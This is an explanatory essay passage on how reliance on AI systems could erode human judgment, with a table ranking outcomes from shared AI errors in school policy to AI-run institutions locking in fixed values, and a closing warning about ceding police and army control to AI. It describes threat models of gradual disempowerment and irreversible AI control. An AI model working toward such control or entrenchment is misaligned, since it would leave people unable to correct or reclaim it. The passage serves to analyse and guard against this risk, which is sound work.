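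An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could achieve. Most harms that AI collectives might do to people's judgment are far less severe.

| Outcome | What it would take | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Many school districts adopt a mistaken policy | Agents share an error and few people check it | Yes, once someone notices and others listen |
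| A profession can no longer check AI's work | A generation of beginners never learns the skills | Probably, but retraining could take decades |
| People lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state | AI replaces people in most roles, and resistance fails | Disputed, and harder the longer they wait |
| One set of values rules for millions of years | A dominant AI-run institution with fixed values and no rivals | No |

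Recoverable harm can still be very serious. If doctors relied for 20 years on advice from AI systems that shared a mistake, many patients could die before anyone corrected it. Preventing that is reason enough to keep skilled critics and independent sources, even for someone who thinks permanent lock-in is impossible.

The danger is that people could go from correcting errors slowly to not correcting them at all, perhaps without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much popular content people still create, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how complicated laws become. These figures would measure how much work people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. Governments could test that by having people run a service without AI for a week, or by checking whether officials who overrule the systems are ever right.

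Some decisions deserve more caution because they are harder to reverse. A school board can lift a phone ban at its next meeting if it regrets the decision, but a country that gives AI systems control of its police and army may later find that no one can take that control away.
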